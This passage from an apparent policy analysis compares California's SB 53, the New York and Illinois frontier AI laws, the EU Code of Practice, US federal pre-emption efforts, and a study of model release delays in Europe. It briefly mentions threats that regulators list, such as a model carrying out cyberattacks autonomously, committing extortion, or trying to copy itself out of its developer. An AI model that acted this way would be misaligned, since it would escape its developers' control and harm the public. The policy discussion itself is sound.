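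The regimes also define the risks differently. Kodama and Chen's lists show that California covers cyberattacks that a model carries out autonomously, while the Code covers cyber offence more generally. If a criminal gang directs a model through an attack on a power grid, the Code clearly covers the risk, but California's definition may not. California also names theft and extortion by a model acting alone, which the Code does not list separately. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, warns that such differences may seem small but have often held up legislation.

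A company can deal with the differences by covering every risk on either list, but this increases its liability. For example, the Code requires a signatory to state which attackers its security must stop, including insiders and a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. If the company publishes that goal in its Californian framework and fails to meet it, it could face penalties in both the EU and California. This gives it a reason to send the AI Office a fuller text than it publishes, as OpenAI's arrangement with its Frontier Governance Framework allows. Companies are therefore likely to keep separate documents even where one would satisfy every regulator.

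### Clauses that connect the laws

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework. METR cites this clause in its template, for the statement that the framework "aims to" meet or exceed the Code. That is a much weaker promise than a commitment to follow the Code, which would make the Code enforceable in California.

California can also accept a federal rule in place of SB 53's incident-reporting duty, under section 22757.13. OES must first designate the federal rule, and the developer must tell OES that it intends to rely on it. The developer would still owe California its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the clause, as a safe harbour for developers that comply with federal standards at least as rigorous as SB 53's, suggests a broader exemption.

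OES may designate a federal guidance document as well as a law or regulation. A developer that chose to rely on the guidance and then failed to meet it would violate SB 53, so California could penalise the developer even though no federal agency could enforce the guidance. But the federal scheme does not have to require reports to California, so OES might receive less information than it does now.

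Illinois is stricter and will accept a federal law only if it requires independent audits. New York's office can use its rule-making power to match its reporting forms to a federal scheme. The California and Illinois clauses cover only federal rules, so a developer cannot send either state its EU report instead.

A company that has not signed the Code can compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, according to the Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote. Meta, which has not signed, could start that comparison from its Californian framework. It should expect more requests for information than a signatory, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

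### The federal campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the US Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal California's SB 53. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, which is harder while Congress has passed no frontier AI law.

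Federal pressure on states can work without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broader law than SB 53, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. In February, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill with the same computing threshold as California's. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

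Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Almost a year later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year pre-emption.

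Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing risks, hiring outside auditors or reporting incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those are the main subjects of the three state laws. A state might argue that the word "new" protects laws already in force.

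On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California could not keep its 15-day one. Laws that differ in kind would be harder to compare. For example, a federal law might require an audit every two years by an auditor the government chooses, while Illinois requires one every year by an auditor the company chooses. Courts or an agency would have to decide which was more protective.

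*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her party will control both chambers from January, but its seats, at least 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate, are too few to override a presidential veto or end a Senate filibuster without Republican votes. A law that keeps strong state rules in place therefore needs some Republican support and probably Trump's signature.

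### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, it calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding".

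The accord is voluntary and has no statute behind it, so nobody can fine a company for ignoring it, and it does not override state law. A company that hires an auditor to meet the accord could use the same auditor to comply with Illinois law, but only Illinois specifies by law what the auditor must check. If a signatory falsely claimed to have had an audit, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could treat the claim as deceptive. They would have a much weaker case if the company admitted that it had not hired an auditor.

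### What would remain without a federal replacement

The table assumes that Congress overrides the three state laws' rules on developers and puts nothing in their place, as the 2025 ban would have done.

| Duty under state law | What would remain |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Voluntary frameworks; the EU framework, which the AI Office sees in full |
| Publish a transparency report | Voluntary system cards; the EU Model Report, which is mostly confidential |
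| Report critical safety incidents | Reports of serious incidents to the EU |
| Summarise risk from internal use | Possibly some EU duties, though their reach is uncertain |
| Have a yearly audit, in Illinois | Voluntary audits, including any under the White House Accord |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | General consumer protection law |

The public would lose more than the AI Office would, because the EU's rules send most of the information to the regulator. Companies would probably keep publishing system cards for their main models, as most did before SB 53, but they could shorten or skip one when it was inconvenient. California's case against OpenAI could continue if Congress spared generally applicable laws, as the FRONTIER Act would. Special protection for whistleblowers might also survive a bill limited to transparency, audits and incident reports, but it would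 be less useful because companies would have fewer legal duties whose violation employees could report.

Even a temporary ban on state AI laws could delay them for years. If Congress passed a three-year ban in mid-2027 that covered laws already enacted, Illinois's audits could not begin until mid-2030, two and a half years late. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia objected to the three-year term in the FRONTIER Act, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

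### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI thinks the states can prepare the way for a federal law through what it calls "reverse federalism". As The Next Web describes it, states adopt compatible versions of the same core protections while Congress debates, and those protections eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". OpenAI also wants Congress to act. It published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the day after a White House order on advanced AI, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

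The states have converged quickly. Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York and Illinois followed it within a year. Utah's failed bill and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

However, a standard that depends on compatible laws can spread the template's faults as well as its strengths. New York and Illinois both copied the incident definition that left it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. States can correct a shared mistake like this only if their laws are free to differ. OpenAI was right to ask California to cover models in training ahead of the other states, even though this would have made the three laws less alike, at least for a time.

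The industry's main objection is cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December debate that conflicting rules burden companies, especially small ones, and could lead some services to leave a state. He gave the example of online safety laws that require a company to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it can use to do so. CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

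This objection is somewhat persuasive for the 131 state AI laws that CCIA counted in 2025, but much less so for the three frontier laws. Those laws place their heaviest duties only on large developers, which can use much of the same text in each state. Some differences, such as separate portals and schedules for reporting the same facts, seem to add work without adding safety. States could fix these by agreeing on one form and one deadline. New York's faster reports and Illinois's audits, however, give officials information that California's law does not.

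Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at the debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. This would give companies more consistency without lowering the standard. The National Governors Association has proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division, catastrophic risk fits better with the federal government, but until Congress acts, the states' laws are the only American ones that specifically require frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

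### Delayed releases in the EU and UK

Regulation can also harm the public if it leads companies to withhold their models. To measure this, GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compared release dates in the EU and UK with those in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

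Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. UK users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a widely used capability index. EU users waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European developers could build on the model from the start.

The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. They attribute nine to other factors, such as limited computing power or poor language support, which leaves three without a clear main cause. The 68 cases probably count a model twice if a company delayed it in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, or 67 in total.

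Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly its effect on training models with personal data. Image, audio and video features seem to have faced more difficulty than text. One author, John Lidiard, told Euronews (2026) that European policymakers should consider the risk that regulatory barriers will delay access to the latest models.

The study has not been formally peer reviewed, and it counts a minor update the same as a flagship model. Companies also don't always explain delays honestly, since blaming a regulator is easier than admitting that a product isn't ready. Still, the figures are good evidence that delays happened and that most releases reached Europe on time.

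GovAI's study gives little support to the claim that frontier safety rules keep models out of Europe. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, and no public release that companies delayed or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes delays to the GDPR instead. GovAI also notes that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and the limited-access version of Mythos, and suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier.

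The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Some delays since then may be an intended effect of the rules, because a signatory of the Code must hold back a model until it finds the risks acceptable. A follow-up study would need to separate those delays from ones caused by paperwork.
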